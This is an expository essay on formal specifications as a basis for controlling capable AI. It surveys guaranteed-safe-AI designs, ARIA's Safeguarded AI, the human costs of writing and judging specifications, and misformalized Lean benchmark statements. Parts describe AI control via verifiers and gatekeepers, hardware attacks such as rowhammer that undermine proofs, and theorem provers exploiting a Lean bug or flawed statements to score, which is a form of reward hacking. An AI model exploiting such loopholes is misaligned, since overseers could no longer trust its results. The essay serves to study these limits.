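The chemist can replace "not toxic" with a list of tests, such as whether the molecule blocks a certain ion channel in the heart or causes mutations in bacteria, but a drug that passes them can still be harmful. AstraZeneca withdrew the thrombin blocker ximelagatran in 2006 because it damaged some patients' livers, mostly after more than a month of use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that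 also depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed. Even complete knowledge of cells wouldn't determine how much bleeding is acceptable to prevent one stroke.

The finished specification might look like this:

```
find m such that
  mass(m) ≤ 500
  K_sim(m, P) ≤ 2
  cost(m, catalogue, reactions) ≤ 50
  heart_sim(m) ≥ 30
  mutation_sim(m) = false
```

P stands for thrombin's structure, and the last two conditions are all that remains of "not toxic".

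### What the specification still reveals

A pharmacologist could tell from these lines that somebody wants an anti-clotting pill for humans, because the target is a clotting enzyme, one test concerns the heart, and 500 is a well-known rule-of-thumb limit for the molecular mass of oral drugs. There is also a budget. The four numbers carry 20 bits in total if the chemist picked each from 32 equally likely values.

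A solver restricted to chemistry could infer little from such a specification. Its operators can also replace a name like `heart_sim` with `f4` without changing the task, though they can't remove the numbers.

The catalogue reveals much more, because a list of 100,000 prices records what people buy and sell, and a solver that learns to predict prices from structures has learned something about demand. This knowledge of markets wouldn't help it much with fooling an inspector. A chemist who still wants to avoid revealing it can limit the number of reaction steps instead of supplying prices, and accept a worse estimate of the cost.

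Toxicity could become the biggest leak, because developers may be tempted to train a neural network on experts' judgements and let it decide what counts as toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues include specifications of this type in their survey, with logic at the top level and neural networks for human concepts that are hard to define. A solver that can query such a network thousands of times can learn the judgements it encodes. The top of their scale is a specification that encodes everything people might want in every context. That would eliminate vague requests, but only by giving the solver a more detailed description of people than any written so far.

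### Are formal libraries free of people?

Specifications use terms such as `Prime`, which come from libraries that people wrote. Like puzzles, these libraries contain information about their designers.

Some of the traces are easy to remove. Files in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, begin with their authors' names and contain explanations in English. In the main library of Metamath, another proof assistant, comments record who contributed a theorem and when. Names of concepts can also carry history, as with Mathlib's `IsNoetherian`, which refers to the mathematician Emmy Noether. A program could delete the comments and replace every name with a number, and the finished proofs would still check, because the kernel doesn't use any of this information.

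Human choices are harder to remove from definitions. In Mathlib, any number divided by zero is zero. Mathematics doesn't require this, but it saves users from proving that the denominator isn't zero whenever they write a fraction. Developers could in principle get rid of such choices by writing everything out in the basic language of set theory. But the logician Adrian Mathias calculated that the number 1 would take 4,523,659,424,929 symbols to write out in full in the formal system of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians. So a usable library needs definitions, and people choose which concepts to define.

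People also choose which theorems to prove. According to *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), they had proved more than 100,000 in Lean by 2023, out of infinitely many possible ones. A solver trained on a stripped library might learn to predict which statements mathematicians think are worth recording, and perhaps how long a proof can get before they break it into pieces. Strictly speaking, this is a human model, since it predicts what people do. It is about as narrow as knowing which moves chess players overlook, and it seems less useful for deception because it concerns what mathematicians find interesting rather than what they fail to notice.

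A library for medicine or engineering would be different because its definitions of "adverse event" or "acceptable load" would contain decisions about how much risk people will accept. Deleting the comments would not remove those decisions.

### Proposals that rely on specifications

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use formal specifications to control AI systems far more capable than people. However intelligent a system is, they argue, it can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They want powerful AI to run only if its code comes with a proof that it meets its specification. They would also put "provable contracts" into hardware, so that a machine checks that an action complies with a specification before carrying it out. For example, a DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety.

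Such proofs may be very hard to find, but they are easy to check. Metamath has a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI find the algorithms, write the code and prove it correct. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them check that nothing is missing.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of designs, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each has three parts:

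- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which establishes that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the tank, the world model would describe how heat builds up and how fast the valve moves. The specification could be the rule in the table. The verifier would check a proof that the AI's control program never breaks that rule in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues don't allow unlimited goals in a safety specification. They want the system to be able to satisfy the specification completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising. "Under 200 grams" meets this requirement, but a solver told to make something as light as possible can still gain by exploiting a loophole to save another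 gram.

None of this requires a human-blind solver. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly leave open how developers produce the AI, which may know a great deal about people as long as its output passes the check. They use the specification to filter the system's output, whereas supporters of human-blind solvers want it to limit what goes into the system.

These two aims can conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include human behaviour. If the solver has to prove that its plan won't harm anyone, it needs access to the world model, so it receives a model of human behaviour along with the task.

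They suggest a partial solution, though they propose it to keep world models understandable rather than to hide information about people from the solver. The world model can list things that people might do, without predicting which they will do, and the verifier then has to confirm that the system is safe in every case. The specification for the bracket could allow an 80-kilogram person to stand on it at any moment, without giving the solver any information about how likely that is. The bracket would then be four times as heavy as the lamp alone requires, and for something like a transit system, designing for everything passengers might do could be prohibitively expensive.

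Dalrymple and colleagues describe one component that comes much closer to a human-blind solver: an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. They expect it to have no significant knowledge of the world outside mathematics and computer science, which would limit its potential to seek power. But they would train it on the written literature of both fields, so it would still learn from text that people wrote for each other.

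### The present state of Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is putting £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within agreed limits. One part would help experts write the world model and the specification, another would search for proofs, and a third would train a controller that is easy to verify. All three would build on existing frontier models, so the plan did not depend on the models being ignorant of people.

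The programme has changed a lot since then. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November, the programme's director at the time said he had expected to select no team for the planned machine-learning research, because ordinary AI models would soon have many of the abilities it was meant to develop. ARIA cancelled that research. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moved the research's £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann also considers international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Dalrymple advises it.

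The programme's main applications are now in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million and has dropped a planned second round for systems that combine software with physical processes. Existing projects of that kind continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to model its supply chains, which suggests that formal models of systems run by people require a lot of human knowledge.

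ARIA says it made the shift mainly because AI has advanced faster than it expected and the need for secure software has become urgent, not because nobody can specify the physical world. Still, formal specifications have their best record in software. Ammann gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

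### Proofs about a world that nobody can fully describe

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may well find that way. This is a good reason to want proofs about computers, but it is much less helpful for a drug, because nobody has a list of the states of a human body.

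*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) bases its argument on the difference between verifying software and guaranteeing a physical outcome. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain bugs in the code but did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only around 20% of the risk to software. Dickson knows of no physical system that has the kind of guarantee called for by proposals for formally verifying AI safety.

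Living things are harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need initial measurements, and a map of one millionth of a human brain already takes up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

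A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the objection is to a much more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. They suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This is much easier to specify, since a program can compare each order with a list, but the guarantee doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list. Dickson's objection does apply to Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote of designs that are "provably safe for humans".

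One can also prove useful things without simulating everything. For example, a line of algebra is enough to prove that a weight on a frictionless spring will never swing further than its energy allows, however long it keeps moving. Engineers can choose designs with such simple limits, but the human body didn't evolve to make proofs easy.

Dalrymple and colleagues' first reply to the worry that the world is too complex to model is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound can be weak, falling to about 37% over a thousand steps when ε is one in a thousand. Using it also requires knowing ε, which is difficult when the errors come from things nobody has thought of.

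They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but the AI's model might consist of numbers that people can't audit, which would make it useless as a basis for a proof. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write a world model, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee.

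A proof can fail because the hardware behaves in ways the proof doesn't account for. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the "rowhammer" attack, in which a program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected one until the protected cell changes too. A proof based on the circuit diagram would wrongly rule this out. Dalrymple and colleagues would respond by extending the proofs to cover sensors and chips, with protocols that reveal tampering. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, and concludes that somebody would have to keep inspecting it.

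(The least worrying version of the objection comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes. He warns that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can forbid a system to leave those conditions.)

Most of these objections are about guarantees, but a human-blind solver can be useful without one. If the thrombin simulator is wrong, the chemist finds out in the laboratory and has wasted some time and money. The specification only has to describe what the chemist wants well enough that some of the answers are good. Guarantees matter when people can't safely try the answer first. Dalrymple and colleagues include an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate among their examples, and those could only be tried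 on the Earth itself.

The generality of formal specifications also has a drawback that AlphaFold's input file doesn't. *Formal Verification is Overrated* notes that as soon as a problem-solving tool exists, somebody will ask it for the best action to take, as a series of commands for a robot. A loop that sends each command to the robot then turns the tool into an agent. Anyone with a sufficiently general specification language and a model of the robot's surroundings could write that request. If people are nearby, the user has to either include their likely reactions, which gives the solver a human model, or leave them out and get a plan that doesn't account for them.

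## What formal specifications demand of the people who write and read them

The chemist who wants a thrombin blocker ends up with a specification of only a few lines, but it requires three kinds of work. Someone has to learn the notation. Someone has to write the specification, which means making every decision that a request in English leaves to its reader, and someone has to judge whether the result matches what the chemist meant. A beginner faces all three tasks at once, so they are easy to confuse, but AI has made the first two much easier than the third.

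### Learning the language

For people who already program, learning is probably the smallest cost. The best-known example is TLA+, a language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport for describing how a system may move from one state to the next. A program called a model checker then searches the possible states for one that breaks a rule. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, Amazon's engineers have worked this way since 2011. *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper* reports that seven teams were using TLA+, and that engineers from entry level upwards learned it from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. Some did so in their evenings and weekends, without further training. (The engineers who wrote this were also trying to persuade colleagues to adopt the language, so it may be a little rosy.)

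A language is easier to learn if it matches how its users already think. Several Amazon teams use a newer language, P, for storage and databases, according to P's *Case Studies*. Engineers write a design in P as a set of machines that send each other messages, which is how most of Amazon's developers already picture their systems.

Familiar words can also mislead. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied students using a language in which `after` means "at the next moment". Some students wrote `after` between two events, as in English. The program accepted these formulas but, without warning, treated the space before `after` as "and", which changed their meaning. The language's maintainers have since agreed to change how it treats such spaces.

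### One dose, or several

Temporal logic, the notation of the rule about the tank's valve, is easy to misread. Suppose a pump should give a patient exactly one dose, at any moment. A natural way to write this is:

```
eventually (dose and after (always (not dose)))
```

Here `eventually` means now or at some later moment, and `always` means from that moment on. In English, the formula seems to say that at some point the pump gives a dose, and that from the next moment on it never gives another. Now suppose the pump does this:

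```
dose, nothing, dose, nothing, nothing, nothing, ...
```

At the third moment the pump gives a dose, and it never gives one again. That makes the formula true, even though the patient has had two doses. The mistake is to read `eventually` as picking out the first dose, when any dose will do. A pump could give a thousand doses and still obey the rule, as long as it stopped in the end. The correct version also has to forbid earlier doses:

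```
(not dose) until (dose and after (always (not dose)))
```

Greenman and colleagues posed this problem using a red light instead of the pump. Fifteen students and two researchers in formal methods, the field that develops such notations, made the mistake described above. The same assumption appears in a published robotics paper.

All the participants had met temporal logic before. They translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English, with these results:

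| Participants | Wrong formulas | Wrong English |
|---|---|---|
| Students on a logic course (2021) | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

People made about twice as many mistakes writing formulas as reading them. They would probably do better at work, where a tool can show them how a formula behaves, but these formulas were also very short and involved only three lights.

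### Judging a finished specification

To judge a formula, a reader has to read it, work out everything it permits, and check that all of that is acceptable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people on this. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and 13 rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a temporal logic specification for the blue team's movements. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet it.

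On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid", and they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan.

The symbols don't seem to have been the main obstacle. The specifications came as a raw formula, indented English or a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference to the scores. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. The task was new to everyone, and practice might help a lot. Still, Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called formal specifications understandable to humans, and none had tested that claim on anyone except their own authors.

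*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) came close to isolating the difficulty of judging, because its 86 participants were Python programmers who didn't have to write anything. They read short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of Python that should be true whenever the function returns a right answer. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as good as guessing, and were equally confident in both cases.

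One function returns the items that two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion keeps repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it requires [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the error. People did better when they could compare an assertion with the function's description piece by piece. Explanations in English did not help overall, and incomplete ones made people more confident than no explanation did. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

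Bayes' rule can be applied to these figures, as it was to the transit designers' approval. People accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones, so their approval raises the odds that an assertion is correct by a factor of about 1.45. If 80% of an AI's specifications are correct, one that people approve has only about an 85% chance of being correct. Nobody was trying to deceive the participants, and the assertions came from models that are now several years old. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

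### What verified software has cost

The verified operating system core seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and roughly 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of C, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the total effort at about 22 person-years. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) counts only 12 person-years, probably because it leaves out the work of building general proof tools, and estimates the cost at $350 per line of code, which comes to about $3 million.

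Almost all of the effort of verifying seL4 went into proofs. The seL4 team reports that the top-level specification took about four person-months to write. A solver that finds its own proofs would therefore spare its users most of this work, though they would still have to get the specification right.

Long specifications also take disproportionately more effort to prove. Experience with seL4 suggests that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the size means about four times the work. Changes can take a lot of work too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) mentions one new seL4 feature that took around a person-year to re-verify.

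AI has made proofs much cheaper to produce. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose core has 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days, or at most a little over half a person-year of the two researchers' time, and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus computer rental. The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, about 240 for each line of code. Nobody has to read the proofs because a proof assistant checks them. When the code changed, updating the proofs typically took two prompts and 35 minutes of agent time. The slowest update, which also required changing the specification, took 12.2 hours.

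Kaashoek and Zeldovich also barely needed to think about the proof language. After the main work was done, an agent translated the whole project from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean. When one of them switched their shared files to the Lean version, the other noticed little except the extra speed. But they still had to decide what to prove and how to organise it. They wrote 6,058 prompts, containing about three times as much text as their paper, and in the long ones they mostly told the agents which abstractions to use. Both are specialists in verified software, so the result doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

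People also still had to judge whether the specification was right. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem describes what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. Its meaning depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and on an existing processor model of about 21,000 lines. That is a small fraction of the whole, but if one of those definitions is wrong, the proof assistant cannot detect the error. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their hardware model with other implementations and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless. In one of the more serious ones, the model's disk handled requests in order, but an emulated disk did not always do so.

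### Tools for the person who has to judge

New tools try to reduce how much a person has to read. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, present a program that draws a map of a Lean project, showing which definitions and theorems depend on which others. A reviewer picks the theorem they care about, and a feature called Lean Compass works out what else they need to read:

1. It starts with the theorem's statement and collects every project definition and theorem that the statement mentions.
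2. It looks inside each definition for further definitions, and continues until there are no more.
3. It ignores anything that appears only in a theorem's proof, since Lean's kernel checks proofs and they can't change what the theorem says.

It treats Lean's standard library and Mathlib as already correct. This cut the list from 227 items to 14 for a theorem about Brownian motion (the random jiggling of small particles), and from 1,963 to 5 for Carleson's theorem, a result about waves.

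The savings are much smaller when most of the content is in definitions. The number of items left to read fell by an average of about 99% for a project on prime numbers, 69% for a physics library and 27% for a cryptography project. This is bad news for engineering, because the thrombin specification consists almost entirely of definitions. Yanahama and Sannai measured only this number, not how long people took to review the items or whether they noticed more errors.

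Other tools help people read specifications. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a reviewer change a Lean statement and see the effect. For example, n − m + m = n holds for natural numbers n and m with m ≤ n. If the reviewer removes the condition m ≤ n, which looks unnecessary, the tool finds a counterexample in less than half a second. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 + 1 is 1, not 0.

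On 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or not, the tool's warnings were right 88% to 96% of the time, depending on how strictly one counts a warning. But they caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, and a tool can't detect that without information about what the author meant.

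ProofPatch also tracks when a review is out of date. Che and colleagues simulated 12,898 reviews of theorems in Mathlib and followed them through real edits to the library. Of the 118 reviews that somebody would have had to repeat, 78 were of theorems whose own text had not changed, but something they depended on had. People may therefore have to judge a specification more than once.

Examples might be the most useful aid. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that shows users examples of behaviour that fits a formula. The researchers found it useful even though they were trained in logic. A tool like this could show the writer of the pump rule a patient receiving two doses, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than the formula.

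### Does AI remove the cost?

With AI, people who can describe precisely what they want can skip most of the work of learning a language. AI has also reduced the work of writing, although somebody still has to make the decisions. The usual reply is that somebody must also judge what the result means. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, says that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct, and considers checking specifications the central bottleneck. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says that AI has changed how much work it takes to produce a proof but not, by itself, how much it takes to trust one.

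This reply is right, but AI can help with the judging too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that people had already formalised and reviewed. But AI judges also miss mistakes. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged software specifications that it had written itself, and accepted 49 of the 191 that failed a concrete test.

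How much AI can help probably depends on whether the user's intention exists in writing. A theorem in a journal is stated precisely in words, which an AI can compare with the formal version. The chemist has only the phrase "not toxic". An AI can point out that the specification doesn't mention the liver, but it can't work out from the request how much bleeding the chemist would accept to prevent a stroke. It can only ask, and the chemist then has to think about a question they may never have considered.

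### Who formal language would shut out

Without a translator, most people could not use a solver that accepted tasks only in formal language. The Amazon engineers who learned TLA+ in a few weeks already worked with software. A nurse, a farmer or a chemist who doesn't program would have much more to learn, and might need the solver only once or twice. Small companies and poor countries would have trouble hiring specialists. Even many mathematicians would have to learn a proof assistant first.

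These people could ask an expert to write the specification, but the expert might misunderstand the request, and they could not easily check the result. For example, a nurse may know exactly how patients pull out their tubes but be unable to tell whether a formula allows for it.

Formal specifications would also make it harder for people affected by a task to object to it. Residents can read a plain-language proposal for a tram line and complain that it ignores noise at night. If the proposal is a list of formulas, they might not discover that it leaves out noise until the trams are running.

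## Correct answers to a formal statement that says the wrong thing

A tram line can meet every formula in its specification and still keep residents awake, even though the program that checked the formulas made no mistake. The cause is the specification gap, the difference between what a formal specification means and what its author meant by it. In mathematics, such an error is called a misformalization, a formal statement that does not faithfully express the intended one.

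A proof assistant can establish almost beyond doubt that an answer satisfies a formal specification, but it cannot check whether the specification's author would be happy with that answer. If the specification doesn't match what its author wants, a wrong answer can pass the check or a good answer can fail it. Wrong answers that pass are usually worse, because somebody may act on them.

### Sorting a list

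Suppose a user wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies only that the output is in order, so that no number is larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof assistant would accept a proof of that, and rightly. The user can add conditions, but the first few attempts still let wrong answers through. For the input [3, 1, 3]:

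| Conditions on the output | An output that passes |
|---|---|
| In order | [] |
| In order, and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, as long as the input, and with the same values in it | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, with each value as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] |

Only one list meets the last specification, so a solver can't exploit it. The specification is still wrong if the user wanted the largest number first.

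Most programmers would catch these mistakes, because they know what a sorted list looks like before they write the specification. Someone who specifies a new drug or an unproved theorem has no known answer to compare the result with.

### Two traps in Lean

Lean's rule that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero can make a true theorem false. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example of the damage from FormalMATH, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for theorem provers. The problem concerns two sets of numbers:

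- M contains every number of the form a² + 1
- N contains every number of the form b² − 4b + 5

where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that N contains all of M and something more. On paper, setting b to 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, 1 and 2, and larger values give 5, 10, 17 and so on. So N is M with the number 1 added. In Lean, 1 − 4, 4 − 8 and 9 − 12 are all zero, so the first three values of b all give 5. N loses both 1 and 2, and M is now the larger set. The Lean statement is false and no solver can prove it, even though its formulas look the same as the ones on paper.

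A formal statement can also have conditions that nothing can satisfy. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a statement is true whatever its conclusion. One Olympiad problem is about an endless word made of the letters a and b that repeats with shortest period N. To express "shortest", an early Lean version in the benchmark CombiBench required that no number smaller than N be a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so 0 is a period of every word and no word meets the condition. A solver can derive a contradiction in a few lines and "prove" the problem's conclusion, which is about how many short words of a certain kind appear, without looking at any of them. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

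*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems in Lean run from Google DeepMind, warns that an answer can change the meaning of the question. Suppose an author asks for the value of 1 / 2 * 2 without specifying the kind of number. The value is 1 if the numbers are fractions but 0 if they are natural numbers, because Lean then rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. Lean determines the kind of number only after processing both sides of the equation, so a solver can choose the interpretation by choosing the answer. The collection prevents this by requiring authors to declare the kind of answer in advance.

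### When the checking software is at fault

A false result can also pass the check when the formal statement is correct. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three of the proofs that DeepSeek reported for its theorem prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, relied on a bug in Lean. The proofs used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits and could leave behind a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns the user about such placeholders, but in versions before 4.20.0, a second error in the same proof could stop Lean before it gave the warning. Lean then reported no problem, although the theorem had never reached the kernel.

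So the kernel's protection against faulty tactics depends on the proof getting to the kernel. This kind of fault has a technical remedy. Lean's developers fixed the bug, and people who run such tests can use a separate program that accepts only proofs resting on a short list of approved axioms. No software update will add the missing condition that a period must be greater than zero. (Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward, whichever side of the kernel it is on.)

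### How many statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of five popular benchmarks. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its conditions contradict each other.

Most of the audit's 4,833 findings are only warnings, so they don't show that nearly half of its 10,318 statements are wrong. For instance, a checker flags a division whenever it can't prove that the divisor isn't zero. Of 55 warnings that the researchers labelled by hand, 13 were false alarms. One statement can also set off several warnings, and some statements are counted more than once. Seven of the 13 benchmark versions in the audit are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same Lean statements divided up differently, so their 74 findings are counted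 twice.

The 398 certified findings aren't an error rate either. Half of them come from one practice in the ProverBench benchmark, whose files declare some facts as axioms that a solver could simply cite. But the checkers also miss whole classes of error. An Olympiad problem in miniF2F asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which its two sides are equal. Some Lean versions leave out the equality cases, and the remaining statement contains nothing for a checker to flag.

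Errors in a formal statement can raise or lower a prover's score. The researchers corrected 20 statements with certified faults and tried two provers on them. Neither prover had solved any of the faulty versions, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In the ProofNet benchmark, where many faults made the statements too weak, corrections lowered the provers' scores.

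The Formal Conjectures collection gives a better idea of what goes wrong when people are careful. It has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Reviewers who know both Lean and the mathematics check every contribution. Contributors have still had to fix 291 misformalizations, which *Formal Conjectures* divides into three levels according to where the error came from:

| Level | What went wrong | Fixed | Example |
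|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lean's grammar | 9 | A misplaced bracket changed what a limit applied to. |
| Translation | Lean's numbers and types ("semantic") | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros beyond a polynomial's last term, so no polynomial qualified. |
| Translation | The content of the problem ("misrepresentation") | 140 | The author left out a condition that was in the text. |
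| Underspecified | Conventions the text didn't spell out | 23 | A question meant for large numbers only also covered small ones. |
| Source | The wording changed as people repeated the problem | 15 | A 1968 paper has "at most", which a 1969 paper dropped. |
| Source | The mathematics in the text was wrong | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 lacked an upper limit. |

Misrepresentation accounts for 48% of the fixes and semantic errors for 35%. At the translation level, someone who knows Lean can find the error by comparing the statement with the text. At the other two levels, the text itself is incomplete or wrong, so the reader has to know what mathematicians would have meant. Only 39 of the 291 fixes were at these two levels, but that may be partly because such errors are harder to find. They are fairly common in textbooks. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, put a large part of the theory of machine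 learning into Lean and had to supply technical assumptions that the standard books routinely leave out.

These 291 errors are only the ones somebody noticed, so they don't give an error rate for the collection. The closest estimate comes from an audit of the first fixed release, which found 14 unfaithful statements in a random sample of 100 from outside the open problems. Seven had slightly different meanings but were no easier than the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Few of these errors let wrong answers into S. But the sample included many simple test statements, and the open problems may well be worse, since nobody has tested them by proving them.

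### Using proofs to test statements

A solver is one of the best tools for finding faulty formal statements. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and to disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures. When it succeeds, people inspect the result and usually find that the statement was misformalized.

To see why this is likely, suppose a library has 1,000 open problems, and 50 of the statements contain a mistake that makes them easy. A solver proves half of those 50 and 1% of the rest, which gives it 25 proofs of faulty statements and about 10 of sound ones. The faulty statements make up 5% of the library but over 70% of the successes. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

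This reasoning depends on the solver being weak. If the solver improves until it can also prove half of the sound problems, the 25 faulty results are hidden among 500, and a proof is no longer a reason for suspicion. People could then only look for proofs that seem too short, which requires a rough idea of how long each proof should be.

When a formal statement is wrong, a disproof is often more informative than a proof. In one Olympiad problem, the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in a plane is marked red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false, and the counterexample shows which condition is missing.

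A failed proof can help reveal an error in a formal statement if people know that the statement should be true. A group has polynomial growth if the number of its elements within n steps of the starting point is at most C × nᵈ for some constants C and d. The Lean definition at first required this for n = 0 too. The starting point itself is always within zero steps, so the count is one, but C × 0ᵈ is zero unless d is zero. Anyone who tried to prove the standard fact that the whole numbers have polynomial growth would get stuck at n = 0 and see what was wrong. For this reason the collection includes 2,144 test statements with easy, known answers. When nobody knows whether a statement is true, a failed proof reveals much less, so the 20 faulty benchmark statements could easily have passed for hard ones.

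The statement is also safer if somebody finalizes it before the proof exists. An AI that writes both can end up with a statement chosen because it was easy to prove. According to a post by the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Boris Alexeev guarded against this by writing the final statement by hand when he used the theorem prover Aristotle to put a proof of Erdős Problem 367 into Lean. In 2026, mathematicians confirmed two major results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, using statements that nobody could have adjusted to suit the proofs because they were already in Formal Conjectures.

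### Erdős Problem 124

Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025 Alexeev gave Problem 124 to Harmonic's AI system Aristotle, which produced a proof in Lean by itself within hours. The proof was correct, but it was not quite the breakthrough it seemed.

The problem starts with some whole numbers d₁, d₂, ..., dᵣ, all different and at least 3, such that

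1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + ... + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

For example, 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now list the powers of each number, starting with 1:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, ...
- 1, 4, 16, 64, ...
- 1, 7, 49, 343, ...

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once.

This follows easily from a known result, Brown's criterion. Merging the lists in order gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9 and so on. By the criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries if the merged list starts with 1 and every later entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. Given an entry x, for each starting number d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the inequality above, these bounds add up to at least x − 1, so x is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it.

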